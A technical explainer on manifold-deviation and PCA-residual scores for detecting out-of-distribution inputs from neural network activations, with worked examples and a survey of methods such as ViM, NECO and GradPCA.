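# Manifold-deviation scores for detecting out-of-distribution inputs in model activations

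## What does it mean for an activation to lie off a manifold?

A manifold-deviation score measures how much of a neural network's internal activity, for a given input, falls outside the patterns that familiar inputs produce. To compute it, researchers run familiar inputs through the network, fit a low-dimensional flat space to the resulting activity, and measure how far the activity for a new input lies from that space. If the score is large, the new input may be of a kind that the familiar inputs did not cover. Researchers apply these scores to both image classifiers and language models. They have no standard name for the quantity and call it residual norm, PCA reconstruction error, off-manifold component or manifold drift.

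### Activations and familiar inputs

A neural network processes an input in a series of steps called layers. Each layer produces an intermediate result, a vector of d numbers called an activation or hidden state. At a given layer, an image classifier usually has one activation per image, while a language model has one per token (a word or piece of a word). The smallest GPT-2 model has d = 768, and Llama 3.1 8B has d = 4,096. Treating these d numbers as coordinates makes each activation a point in d-dimensional space, so we can measure the distance between activations.

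In a transformer, the design behind most language models, a layer does not compute the activation afresh. As Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, writes it out, each token starts as a vector for the token plus a vector for its position, and every layer then adds two updates to the running total. One update comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and the other from a small feed-forward network that works on the single token's vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. (The word "residual" there has nothing to do with the residual defined further down.)

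An input is in-distribution if it comes from a population that someone has chosen to treat as familiar, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, took the network's training data as the familiar population, a natural choice for a classifier. In the benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022), the choice depends on the application. Two of its tests use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs sorted into 10 and 100 classes. In the first test, CIFAR-10 is familiar and CIFAR-100 supplies the OOD images, and in the second they swap roles. The same CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog is therefore in-distribution in the first test and OOD in the second.

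OOD inputs also vary in how much they differ from familiar ones. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, follow the usual division for CIFAR, in which near-OOD images show objects similar to the familiar ones and far-OOD images show digits, textures or scenery. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, also distinguish covariate shift, where the right label stays the same (a cartoon of a cat instead of a photo), from semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class the model was not trained on. They also separate OOD inputs from outliers, since a rare input can still come from the familiar population.

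### The manifold hypothesis

A manifold is a smooth set that looks flat from close up: a circle is a one-dimensional manifold, the surface of a globe a two-dimensional one. The manifold hypothesis holds that activations from a given population crowd around a set of this kind, with far fewer dimensions than the space they live in. Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Manifold Departure*, state it precisely for models that take both images and text. Draw an activation h at random from the population. There is a set M of r dimensions, with r much smaller than d, such that

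Pr[ dist(h, M) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here dist(h, M) is the straight-line distance from h to M, ε is a tolerance, and δ is the small fraction of exceptions allowed. The claim is informative only if ε is small relative to the spread of the activations, because any set M would satisfy it with a large enough ε. Since δ is not zero, some familiar inputs may have activations farther than ε from M.

There is decent evidence that activations lie close to a low-dimensional set. Mabrok estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations in six language models whose activation vectors have between 768 and 2,048 coordinates (d). Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on the set. Mabrok estimated it by comparing each activation's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become more alike as the dimension rises. The estimate peaked at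 about 19 to 22 in every model, or 1–3% of d. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports a similar range, roughly 20 to 25, for the paths that activations trace while a language model reasons. Mabrok had only about 1,800 activations per layer, and nearest-neighbour estimates tend to be too low when points are sparse, so it is probably safest to conclude only that the intrinsic dimension is in the tens rather than the thousands.

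Some evidence goes against the manifold hypothesis. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested the vectors that represent single tokens before the first layer in four open models. Around a given token, they counted how many others fall within a growing radius. On a manifold of low curvature, the logarithm of that count should rise linearly with the logarithm of the radius, with a slope equal to the manifold's dimension. At many tokens the slope changed by more than chance would explain, and they rejected the hypothesis for all four models. Mabrok replies, in effect, that later layers smooth out these irregularities. Robinson and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the irregularities carry through to the output. They also point out that most papers assume the hypothesis without testing it. Most uses of a manifold-deviation score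 make the same untested assumption.

### A flat stand-in for an unknown set

Even where the hypothesis holds, M has no known formula. Zhuang and colleagues state that neither M nor the distance to it can be computed directly, so they store a bank of activations and measure the average distance from a new activation to its nearest neighbours in the bank. A manifold-deviation score uses a simpler substitute for M called the reference subspace, a flat r-dimensional space placed at a chosen centre. Fitting it takes only standard linear algebra, storing it takes r vectors and a centre, and the distance to it can be computed exactly.

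When d = 2, the activations of familiar inputs can be drawn as dots on a sheet of paper. They might form a long, thin cloud that slants up to the right. A line along the length of the cloud, through its centre (the average of the dots), is a one-dimensional reference subspace. The projection of a new activation is the point on this line nearest to it, and the residual is the perpendicular from that point to the new dot. If the new dot is 5 units from the centre and its projection is 4 units from the centre, the residual has length 3 by Pythagoras. The manifold-deviation score is this length, up to a choice of scaling.

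Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to find the line. It subtracts the average from every dot, then picks the direction along which the centred dots spread most, measured by the sum of their squared projections. Each dot's squared distance from the centre is fixed and, by Pythagoras again, equals its squared projection plus its squared residual, so the direction that maximises the sum of squared projections also minimises the sum of squared residuals. In higher dimensions, PCA then picks the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to those already chosen, and repeats this until it has r directions.

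A flat subspace approximates activations quite well locally, but much less well over a whole population. Mabrok found that small neighbourhoods of activations deviate very little from a plane. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) found that the intrinsic dimension was on the order of 10 regardless of model size, while the flat subspace holding 99% of the variance in the same models needed on the order of 1,000 dimensions, a number that grew in proportion to d. They found this even for sentences from a single artificial template. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured effective rank, which counts dimensions by how evenly the spread is shared among them. On broad text, it was about 90% of d in the residual stream.

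These results fit together if the set is thin but bent, like a wire crumpled inside a box. For example, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations for each correct answer. The seven averages lie in order around a loop, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday. A loop is one-dimensional, but a flat space needs at least two dimensions to contain it. A perfectly round loop fits in a plane, but that plane also includes the loop's empty middle, where the residual is zero although no weekday average is nearby. This is one reason residual scores miss some unfamiliar inputs.

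A low-rank reference subspace therefore leaves a residual for familiar inputs too, so a score above zero is informative only when compared with the usual scores for familiar inputs.

### Three sets under one name

Papers that speak of "the manifold" may have any of three sets in mind, and the meaning of "off the manifold" changes with them.

The largest candidate for the manifold is the reachable set, which contains every activation the model can produce at a given layer, even from gibberish. Mabrok defines this set over all token sequences of any length and assumes that the manifold contains all of it. Under that assumption, no input could produce an off-manifold activation.

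The region typical of the training data lies inside the reachable set. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that training creates such a region and that activations concentrate there for inputs the model handles stably. A string of random characters produces a reachable activation, but that activation may well fall outside the region.

An activation can also lie off the manifold formed by the activations of the reference set, which is the set of familiar inputs a practitioner has collected. If the reference set is a few thousand questions about contract law, the activation for a question about chess openings can lie far from every activation in the set, even though it is reachable and the question is typical of what a language model trains on.

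A manifold-deviation score measures an activation's distance from a flat subspace that approximates the reference activations. It uses reference activations because the reachable set, meaning every activation that some input can produce, is far too large to enumerate, and training data are often secret. A high score for a real input means that its activation is unlike those in the reference set, as far as a flat subspace can capture them. It doesn't mean that the model has entered a state no input could cause, since any real input produces a reachable activation by definition. People usually want to know whether the input came from a different population. Li and colleagues argue that, for all methods of this family, this is a different question from whether the activation is far from familiar ones.

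Steering, however, adds a vector to a model's activation in mid-computation to push its behaviour in some direction, and the resulting activation may be one that no input produces. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that the steered activation almost surely matches no prompt's natural activation. The proof starts from the fact that prompts are countable, so the activations they produce are a countable set of points in a continuous space. For any two prompts, it considers the squared distance between the steered activation for one and the natural activation for the other. This distance is an analytic function of the model's weights (it equals its own Taylor series around every point), and an analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only with probability zero. The proof then constructs a set of weights for which the distance is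 not zero. The result covers the common method in which the steering vector is the difference between two group averages. A vector can be built to force a match at one token, but the activations almost surely differ again at the next.

Mishra and colleagues also ran an inversion algorithm on three models of about a billion parameters or fewer. The algorithm works position by position, trying every token in the vocabulary until one reproduces the given activation. It recovered the original prompts from unaltered activations, but failed at the first token when given steered activations, for every model and prompt.

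The theorem is weaker than it sounds because it concerns only exact matches. In exact arithmetic, almost any change, however small, moves a point out of a countable set. The proof does not establish how close a steered activation can come to a natural one, and it does not cover rounding in real hardware. Distance matters more for behaviour than whether the match is exact. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of steering in two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters and found that the odds of a coherent, relevant answer were highest near zero strength and fell on either side. They attribute the fall to activations leaving the typical region. Their model of steering assumes this link and fits the curves well, but they did not measure the distance.

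### Two measures of detection

To test how well a score detects OOD inputs, researchers compute it for in-distribution and OOD inputs and measure how well it separates them. Two common measures are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution input. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold that classifies 95% of the positives correctly. Liang and colleagues, like most later papers, treat in-distribution inputs as the positives, so FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs misclassified as in-distribution at that threshold.

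Suppose twenty in-distribution inputs score 1 through 20, and five OOD inputs score 5.5, 15.5, 18.5, 25 and 30. The OOD input has the higher score in 5 + 15 + 18 + 20 + 20 = 78 of the 100 possible pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution input, so the AUROC is 0.78. To accept 19 of the 20 in-distribution inputs, the threshold must be between 19 and 20. Three of the five OOD inputs fall below it, so FPR95 is 60%.

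AUROC and FPR95 can change by very different amounts. When Liang and colleagues improved a detector for a CIFAR-10 classifier, its AUROC against one set of out-of-distribution images rose from 0.953 to 0.991, which looks like a small improvement, while its FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3%.

Some papers swap the positive and negative classes when they compute FPR95. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, counts anomalies as positives and reports the share of clean inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. In the example above, catching at least 95% of five OOD inputs means catching all five. The threshold then has to drop below 5.5, where it flags 15 of the 20 familiar inputs, so FPR95 becomes 75% instead of 60% on the same scores. AUROC stays the same when the classes are swapped and the sign of the score is reversed, as Hendrycks and Gimpel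 (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

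## How is the score computed from mean activations?

Researchers can fit a reference subspace to all the activations in the reference set, or to a few mean activations, one for each class, task or topic among the familiar inputs. With mean activations, the computation takes seven steps.

1. Choose a layer and a token position, and record the activation there for every input in the reference set.
2. Sort the inputs into K groups and average the activations in each group. This gives K group means, m₁ to m_K.
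3. Average the group means to get the centre, μ = (m₁ + … + m_K) / K.
4. Subtract μ from each group mean and put the results side by side as the columns of a matrix M, which has d rows and K columns.
5. Take the singular value decomposition of M and keep its first r directions as the columns of a matrix U.
6. For a new activation h, compute the residual e = (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ).
7. Report the length ‖e‖ (the absolute score) or the share of squared length ‖e‖² / ‖h − μ‖² (the relative score).

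The singular value decomposition in step 5 is PCA on the group means, so it lists directions in order of decreasing spread. The square of each direction's singular value is the sum of the squared projections of the centred means onto that direction. In step 6, UUᵀ projects a vector onto the reference subspace and I leaves it unchanged, so I − UUᵀ keeps only the part outside the subspace.

Steps 1 to 5 are also used outside detection. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) studied how language models represent the language of a prompt. They took 7,500 competition mathematics problems in English and ten other languages, averaged the activations for each language, and decomposed the eleven centred means. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) does the same with one mean for each value on an ordered scale.

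*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match among published OOD detectors. It follows the steps above for an image classifier, with one group per class, but uses gradients instead of activations. A gradient lists how much the network's output would change with a slight change to each parameter.

### Which layer and which token?

For image classifiers, the activations usually come from the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) explain this choice by neural collapse. When training continues long after the classifier has stopped making mistakes on its training images, each class's penultimate-layer activations cluster around their mean. The activations of familiar inputs then occupy a subspace with about as many dimensions as there are classes. Seleznova and colleagues note that this structure is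 weaker in earlier layers.

Most of the language-model work discussed here uses the activation at the last token of the prompt. Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can depend on the whole prompt. The choice of layer varies more. Wurgaft and colleagues read the weekday activations at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, because they wanted the model to have finished computing the concept. Punglia and colleagues fitted a separate subspace at every layer.

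Activations can differ greatly between nearby positions in a prompt. GLM-Z1, one of the models Punglia and colleagues studied, has a prompt template that ends with a marker telling the model to start reasoning. They compared the activation just before this marker with the one at the end of the prompt. Averaged over layers and languages, the cosine similarity was only 0.645 (identical directions would give 1), and the difference between the two activations was 0.865 times as long as the earlier one. Reference activations and new activations therefore have to come from the same position in the same template. Otherwise, a high score may reflect the template rather than the input.

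### A worked example

Suppose that activations have four coordinates and that there are three groups, with means (3, 0, 1, 0), (0, 3, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). The centre is μ = (1, 1, 1, 0), and subtracting it leaves the centred means

(2, −1, 0, 0), (−1, 2, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, 0, 0).

The decomposition gives squared singular values of 9 and 3. The matching directions are (1, −1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), each divided by √2 to give it length 1. The squared singular values sum to 12, as do the squared lengths of the centred means (5 + 5 + 2), so these two directions account for all the differences between the group means. At rank 2, the reference subspace is the plane of points (x, y, 1, 0) for any x and y.

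For a new activation h = (2, 2, 2, 1), the centred version h − μ is (1, 1, 1, 1), with squared length 4. Its projection onto the plane is (1, 1, 0, 0), which leaves the residual (0, 0, 1, 1), with squared length 2. The absolute score is √2, about 1.41, and the relative score is 2/4 = 0.5.

All three group means have a 1 in the third coordinate and a 0 in the fourth, so any departure from those values counts in full toward the score. Individual familiar activations may well vary in those coordinates, but averaging removes that variation.

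The score can be computed without building the d × d matrix UUᵀ. By Pythagoras, it is enough to compute the r projections Uᵀ(h − μ) and subtract their squares from the squared length of h − μ. For a model with d = 4,096 and a subspace of rank 10, this requires storing eleven vectors and doing about 45,000 multiplications per activation, which is negligible compared with running the model.

Seleznova and colleagues use a similar shortcut for fitting. They work with the K × K matrix MᵀM, whose entries are the inner products between centred group means. It has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the d × d matrix MMᵀ, and multiplying its eigenvectors by M and rescaling the results recovers the directions in U. This shortcut is nearly necessary for gradients, which can have millions of entries. In the example, MᵀM has the rows (5, −4, −1), (−4, 5, −1) and (−1, −1, 2), and its eigenvalues are 9, 3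 and 0.

### Why K groups give at most K − 1 directions

The example has a zero eigenvalue because subtracting the average from the group means makes them sum to zero. The last centred mean is therefore minus the sum of the others and cannot add a new direction, so K centred means span at most K − 1 dimensions. Two groups span at most a line, three at most a plane, and the eleven languages studied by Punglia and colleagues at most ten dimensions.

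The limit still holds when groups differ in size and μ is the average over all activations instead of the average over groups, because a weighted sum of the centred means is then zero and one of them is again redundant. The limit can fail if the means are centred on some other point or not centred at all. Without centring, the three means in the example span three dimensions, including the third coordinate axis, so the squared residual of (2, 2, 2, 1) falls from 2 to 1.

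This is a tight limit for a language model. With eleven groups and d = 4,096, at least 4,086 perpendicular directions lie outside the reference subspace, and movement along any of them counts as deviation. Adding more inputs to the same groups makes the means more precise but adds no dimensions. Adding dimensions requires more groups or a different construction. Punglia and colleagues tried an alternative that works when every problem exists in every language. For each problem, they subtracted the average over its eleven translations, scaled the differences to equal length and ran PCA on all the differences together, which let them go up to rank 100.

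### Fitting the subspace to individual activations

Most published scores skip the averaging and run PCA on individual activations. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, a 2020 paper on image classifiers, used the resulting "feature reconstruction error" as a detection score. For language models, *N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fits a subspace in the same way to last-token activations from benign conversations, then measures whether the activations in a jailbreak attempt (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) deviate from that subspace.

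PCA on individual activations ranks directions by total variance, which is the sum of between-group variance (differences among the group means) and within-group variance (differences among activations in the same group). PCA on group means ranks directions by between-group variance alone. If neural collapse were complete, within-group variance would be zero, and the two methods would give the same subspace for groups of equal size. Real networks don't collapse completely, and there is no obvious reason to expect language models to come close for groups chosen by a researcher.

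Some methods treat within-group and between-group variation separately. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) fits one subspace to all training activations and another to each class, centred on that class's mean. A class subspace captures only variation within the class, whereas a subspace fitted to group means captures variation between groups.

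*WDiscOOD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) first rescales the activations so that the within-class spread is equal in all directions, then finds the directions that best separate the class means. The score has two terms: the distance to the nearest class centre within the subspace these directions span, and a weighted distance to the centre of all the training data in the remaining space. The first term can detect an activation that lies in the subspace but far from every class, such as one in the empty middle of a loop, which a plain residual score misses. The K − 1 limit applies here too. For one classifier with 1,000 classes, the paper keeps 1,000 directions, so at least one of them cannot separate the class means.

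### ViM and its virtual logit

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combined a residual score with the output of an image classifier. The classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, from the penultimate-layer activation x:

l = Wᵀx + b,

where each column of W is a vector for one class and b is a list of constants. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum, which turns them into probabilities. If x changes in a direction perpendicular to all the class vectors, no logit changes, so a detector that looks only at the logits cannot notice. Wang and colleagues wanted a score that could pick up such changes without throwing away what the logits do contain.

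ViM measures activations from the point o = −(Wᵀ)⁺b instead of from the mean activation, which gives the logits and the residual the same origin. Here ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that also exists for matrices that are not square. With this choice of origin, the constants b drop out and each logit is the inner product of x − o with a class vector. This is exact if the class vectors are linearly independent, but usually only approximate if the classifier has more classes than coordinates.

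ViM then subtracts o from the activations of 200,000 training images, stacks the results as the rows of a matrix X, and takes the leading eigenvectors of XᵀX as the principal subspace. This is PCA without centring on the mean. The flat space with the smallest total squared residual for a set of points always passes through their mean, so ViM's subspace can never fit the training activations better than ordinary PCA of the same rank. The residual norm is the length of the part of x − o outside the subspace, as in step 6 but with a different centre and U.

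ViM then turns this length into a logit for an extra class, the "virtual logit" α‖e‖. α is the average of the largest logit over a sample of training images, divided by their average residual norm. It puts the virtual logit on the same scale as the real ones, because otherwise the residual could have a negligible effect on the softmax probabilities or dominate them. The ViM score is the probability that softmax assigns to the extra class.

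Suppose the largest logit averages 10 on training images and the residual norm averages 2, so α = 5. A new image with a residual norm of 3 gets a virtual logit of 15. If its real logits are 12 and 3, the extra class gets a probability of about 0.95, which suggests the image is out-of-distribution. With the same real logits and a residual norm of 2, the virtual logit is 10 and the probability drops to 0.12.

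As Wang and colleagues show, the ViM score ranks inputs in the same order as

α‖e‖ − ln(e^{l₁} + … + e^{l_C}),

where l₁ to l_C are the real logits and the e inside the logarithm is the base of natural logarithms. ViM is thus an absolute residual score with a discount for inputs to which the classifier responds strongly. The discount requires a classifier with class vectors, so it does not carry over directly to a language model whose groups are tasks or topics. The residual norm does.

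### Absolute and relative scores

The absolute score is in the same units as the activations, while the relative score is a proportion between 0 and 1. If θ is the angle between the centred activation h − μ and the reference subspace, the absolute score is ‖h − μ‖ sin θ and the relative score is sin² θ. Both scores depend on the activation's direction from the centre, but only the absolute score also depends on its distance from the centre.

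The absolute and relative scores can rank activations very differently. In the worked example, (11, 1, 2, 1) and (2, 2, 2, 1) have the same residual, so both have an absolute score of 1.41. But (11, 1, 2, 1) lies much farther from the centre, mostly along the subspace, so its relative score is 2/102, or about 0.02, compared with 0.5 for (2, 2, 2, 1). The activation (1.1, 1.1, 1.1, 0.1) is very close to the centre and has an absolute score of only 0.14, yet its relative score is also 0.5. At the centre, the relative score is 0/0, which is undefined.

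It is not obvious which form is better. Seleznova and colleagues prefer an angle-based score and cite earlier evidence that the angle often separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than the size of the residual. Dividing by the activation's length prevents activations that are long for irrelevant reasons from inflating the score, but it also discards the length when it is informative.

Papers also differ in what they divide by. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes a "regularized reconstruction error" from earlier work, which divides the residual of the centred activation by the length of the uncentred one. Ben Ammar and colleagues write their score without centring either part. Like GradPCA, they report the share that lies inside the subspace, so a high value indicates a familiar input. The table applies each formula to the activation (2, 2, 2, 1), using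 U and μ from the worked example, and c stands for h − μ.

| Score | Formula | Value | A high value suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | ‖e‖ | 1.41 | unfamiliar |
| Squared absolute score | ‖e‖² | 2.00 | unfamiliar |
| Relative score | ‖e‖² / ‖c‖² | 0.50 | unfamiliar |
| Regularized reconstruction error | ‖e‖ / ‖h‖ | 0.39 | unfamiliar |
| GradPCA's formula | ‖UUᵀc‖ / ‖c‖ | 0.71 | familiar |
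| NECO's formula | ‖UUᵀh‖ / ‖h‖ | 0.78 | familiar |

GradPCA's formula gives the same information as the relative score, because squaring 0.71 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.5. The two formulas that divide by ‖h‖ cannot be converted this way because they depend on how far the centre is from the origin.

Unlike the absolute score, the relative score also depends on where the centre lies along the reference subspace. Moving the centre along the subspace changes the length of h − μ but leaves every residual unchanged. Punglia and colleagues, following code released by an earlier group, shift the centre after the first decomposition to the point of the fitted flat space nearest the origin. They then decompose again, which gives a subspace with the same directions. In the worked example, the new centre would be (0, 0, 1, 0), and the relative score of (2, 2, 2, 1) would fall from 0.5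 to 0.2 with no change in its residual. The shift does not affect their own measurements, because they apply the formula to differences between two activations, where the centre cancels out.

A relative score for a whole set of inputs can be computed by dividing totals or by averaging the ratios for each input. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use totals in *Prompt Tuning for CLIP on the Pretrained Manifold*, which studies adapting CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by training a few extra input vectors. They divide the sum of the squared residuals over all inputs by the sum of the squared lengths, then subtract the same ratio for the original model. Punglia and colleagues compute a ratio for each vector and average the ratios. For the two activations (2, 2, 2, 1) and (11, 1, 2, 1), the first method gives 4/106, or 0.04, before any subtraction, and the second gives 0.26. The results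 differ because long activations dominate the first calculation, while the second weights all activations equally.

The names vary between papers, as the formulas do, so a score's formula is a safer guide to what it measures than its name. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls the squared residual "residual energy", while Lin and colleagues call it "deviation energy". Yang and colleagues call their difference of ratios "manifold shift" and the effect it measures "manifold drift". Zhuang and colleagues use "manifold departure" for their nearest-neighbour distance, which involves no subspace.

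### Combining several layers

Each layer has its own activations, so it needs its own μ and U and gives its own score. Averaging activations across layers first gives fewer scores. Lin and colleagues divide a model's layers into lower, middle and upper groups, average the last-token activations within each group, and fit one subspace per group. This is simple, but a deviation in a single layer shrinks when it is averaged with normal activations from many other layers.

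The alternative is to compute a score at every layer and combine the scores. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) does this to detect, among other things, backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The backdoor signal appeared in the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle-to-late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma-2, so no single layer would have suited all three. The score at each layer is a simplified Mahalanobis distance, which divides each coordinate by its usual spread, computed on the change in activation from one layer to the next. The same way of combining scores would work equally well for residuals.

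The first step converts each layer's score to a z-score by subtracting the average score of familiar inputs at that layer and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. This puts layers with long and short activation vectors on one scale. The second step combines the z-scores using their covariance matrix, which records how strongly the scores at different layers rise and fall together. This correction matters because each layer only adds updates to a running total, so a deviation at one layer tends to persist at the next, and a plain sum would count it repeatedly.

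A full Mahalanobis distance over the z-scores shows the effect of correlation between layers. If two layers both have a z-score of 3 and their scores are uncorrelated on familiar inputs, the combined distance is √18, or about 4.2. If the correlation is 0.9, the distance is only about 3.1, barely more than one layer gives alone. The distance also rises when scores are unusually low, so a large value does not always mean that the activations are far from their subspaces.

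Adding layers can make detection worse. When Wang and colleagues added lower layers to a Mahalanobis detector on one image classifier, its average AUROC fell from 0.87 with the final activation alone to 0.56, which is close to chance. Each layer's score is worth testing on its own before combining it with the others.

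## What does a reference made of averages leave out?

A group mean captures what the members of a group have in common but not how they differ. The score counts those differences as deviation, so it can be high even for an ordinary, familiar input.

### The expected residual of a familiar input

Take a familiar input from group g and write its activation as h = m_g + w, where w is the difference between this activation and the group mean. Over the whole group, w averages to zero. Its covariance matrix S_g records the within-group variation in each direction. With P = UUᵀ for the projection onto the reference subspace, the residual is

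e = (I − P)(m_g − μ) + (I − P)w.

The squared length of e is the sum of the squared lengths of these two parts and a cross term. The cross term is proportional to w, so it averages to zero. The average squared length of (I − P)w is the total variance of w in the directions perpendicular to the subspace, which is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (I − P)S_g. The expected squared residual is therefore

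E‖e‖² = ‖(I − P)(m_g − μ)‖² + tr((I − P)S_g).

The first term is the squared distance of the group mean from the reference subspace. At rank K − 1 the subspace passes through every group mean, so this term is zero and only within-group variation remains, which the fitting algorithm never measures.

In the worked example with four coordinates, group three has the mean (0, 0, 1, 0). Suppose that half its members have the activation (0, 0, 3, 0) and the other half (0, 0, −1, 0). Subtracting μ = (1, 1, 1, 0) from (0, 0, 3, 0) gives (−1, −1, 2, 0), with squared length 6, and the residual is (0, 0, 2, 0), with squared length 4. The relative score is therefore 4/6, or 0.67, for a member of a familiar group, compared with 0.5 for the test input (2, 2, 2, 1). The absolute score is also higher, at 2 compared with 1.41. Any threshold on either score that flags the test input would also flag the half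 of group three with this activation.

PCA on the individual activations would capture the spread along the third coordinate. If the other two groups do not vary at all, a rank-3 subspace fitted this way contains every familiar activation. The score of (0, 0, 3, 0) drops to zero, while the test input still has a relative score of 0.25 because of its fourth coordinate.

Within-group variation is large in real language models. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, grouped late-layer activations by the next token in the text, then sorted these tokens into ten broad categories. In 13 of 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, 79–91% of the total variance was between activations that preceded the same token. Differences among the ten category means accounted for only 4–12%. In the exception, GPT-2 XL, the category means lie almost on one line, and the shares were 69%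 and 28%. The shares barely changed with model size, or when the number of tokens rose from about 500 to about 25,000. Some of the within-group variance lies along the reference subspace, so it doesn't end up in the residual. But ten means span at most nine dimensions, which leaves many dimensions outside that subspace.

Abrahao argues that the variation within a category stores the context the model needs to choose the next token, and is not noise that more training would remove. Abrahao proves for the binary case that activations in a category cannot collapse to a point if the choice of token within it depends on context. If this argument is right, longer training will not make group means a much better summary of a language model's activations.

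### When group means are a good reference

Group means work well when S_g is close to zero, and image classifiers can come close to this through neural collapse, the clustering of each class's activations around their mean. Papyan and colleagues first described the phenomenon, and *MahaVar* (2026) lists three properties that accompany the clustering:

- The centred class means become equally long and equally far apart in angle, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron in the case of four classes.
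- The classifier's vector for each class lines up with the centred mean of that class.
- The classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

The score depends mainly on the clustering, which is worth measuring directly. Abrahao points out that a popular shortcut, the average cosine between centred class means, is almost uninformative. For K centred means of equal length, this average is always −1/(K − 1), because the means sum to zero. Four such means therefore give −1/3 whether they form a square or a regular tetrahedron.

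In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) measured the within-class share of variance in image classifiers trained on eight specialised datasets. The share was at most 0.07 for five of them, including satellite images and tissue samples, but 0.65 for yoga poses, 0.77 for photographs of waste and 0.90 for photographs of rocks. A network can therefore classify images without collapsing. The authors attribute the difference to how much the images vary within a class.

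Collapse makes the residuals of familiar inputs small, but this helps only if OOD inputs keep larger residuals. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe NECO as depending on OOD activations being nearly perpendicular to the familiar subspace. Yang, Kar and colleagues argue that training on a single kind of image undermines this. If every training image is a satellite image, the training objective doesn't reward the network for recording that fact, so the network may also fail to record that an X-ray is not one. The signal seems to weaken but not disappear. In 38 of 40 data splits, OOD images still had more length outside the main class subspace, on average, than familiar images.

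Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found the opposite. Across the layers of one classifier, stronger collapse was associated with better detection (a correlation of 0.77). However, they trained the classifier on 100 varied classes of everyday images and detected OOD inputs with an energy score, which uses only logits. The two results are compatible if collapse helps as long as the training classes require the network to encode the features that distinguish OOD inputs.

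Language models are unlikely to show neural collapse. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) list four conditions under which researchers expect it: no more than d + 1 classes, equally many examples of each, no similar inputs with different labels, and training that continues after the model stops making errors on the training data. Next-token prediction meets none of them. For example, over half of the stories in their training data open with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows only about three-quarters of the time, so the same context has different labels. They trained 230 small models and found that within-class variation fell with larger models and more training, but did not collapse. Their classes were the tokens that the models were trained to predict. Collapse is even less likely for a researcher's topics or tasks, because models were never trained with those as labels.

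### GradPCA's argument for using gradients

GradPCA, which uses gradients instead of activations, has the most developed argument for a reference made of class means. Seleznova and colleagues begin with the neural tangent kernel, a matrix whose entries are the inner products of the gradients for each pair of training inputs. As a classifier trains, this matrix tends to develop blocks, in which gradients for two inputs of the same class have a large inner product and gradients for inputs of different classes have a small one. In the ideal case, all the gradients in a class are the same, so the C class means contain everything PCA needs and averaging loses no within-class variation.

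Their first theorem applies to any feature vector h(x) that a network computes, whether a gradient or an activation. Let S be the average of h(x)h(x)ᵀ over the familiar population. If h(x) lies even partly outside the column space of S, and h is continuous at x, then x is certainly OOD. This is because familiar inputs have feature vectors inside this space with probability 1. By continuity, inputs close enough to x also have feature vectors partly outside it, so familiar inputs have probability 0 of falling near x.

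Here, an input counts as "OOD" only if it lies where the familiar population has zero probability. Seleznova and colleagues adopt this narrow definition because, for any fixed detector, they can construct an OOD population on which it does no better than guessing. The guarantee doesn't cover an input from a different population that could also have come from the familiar one.

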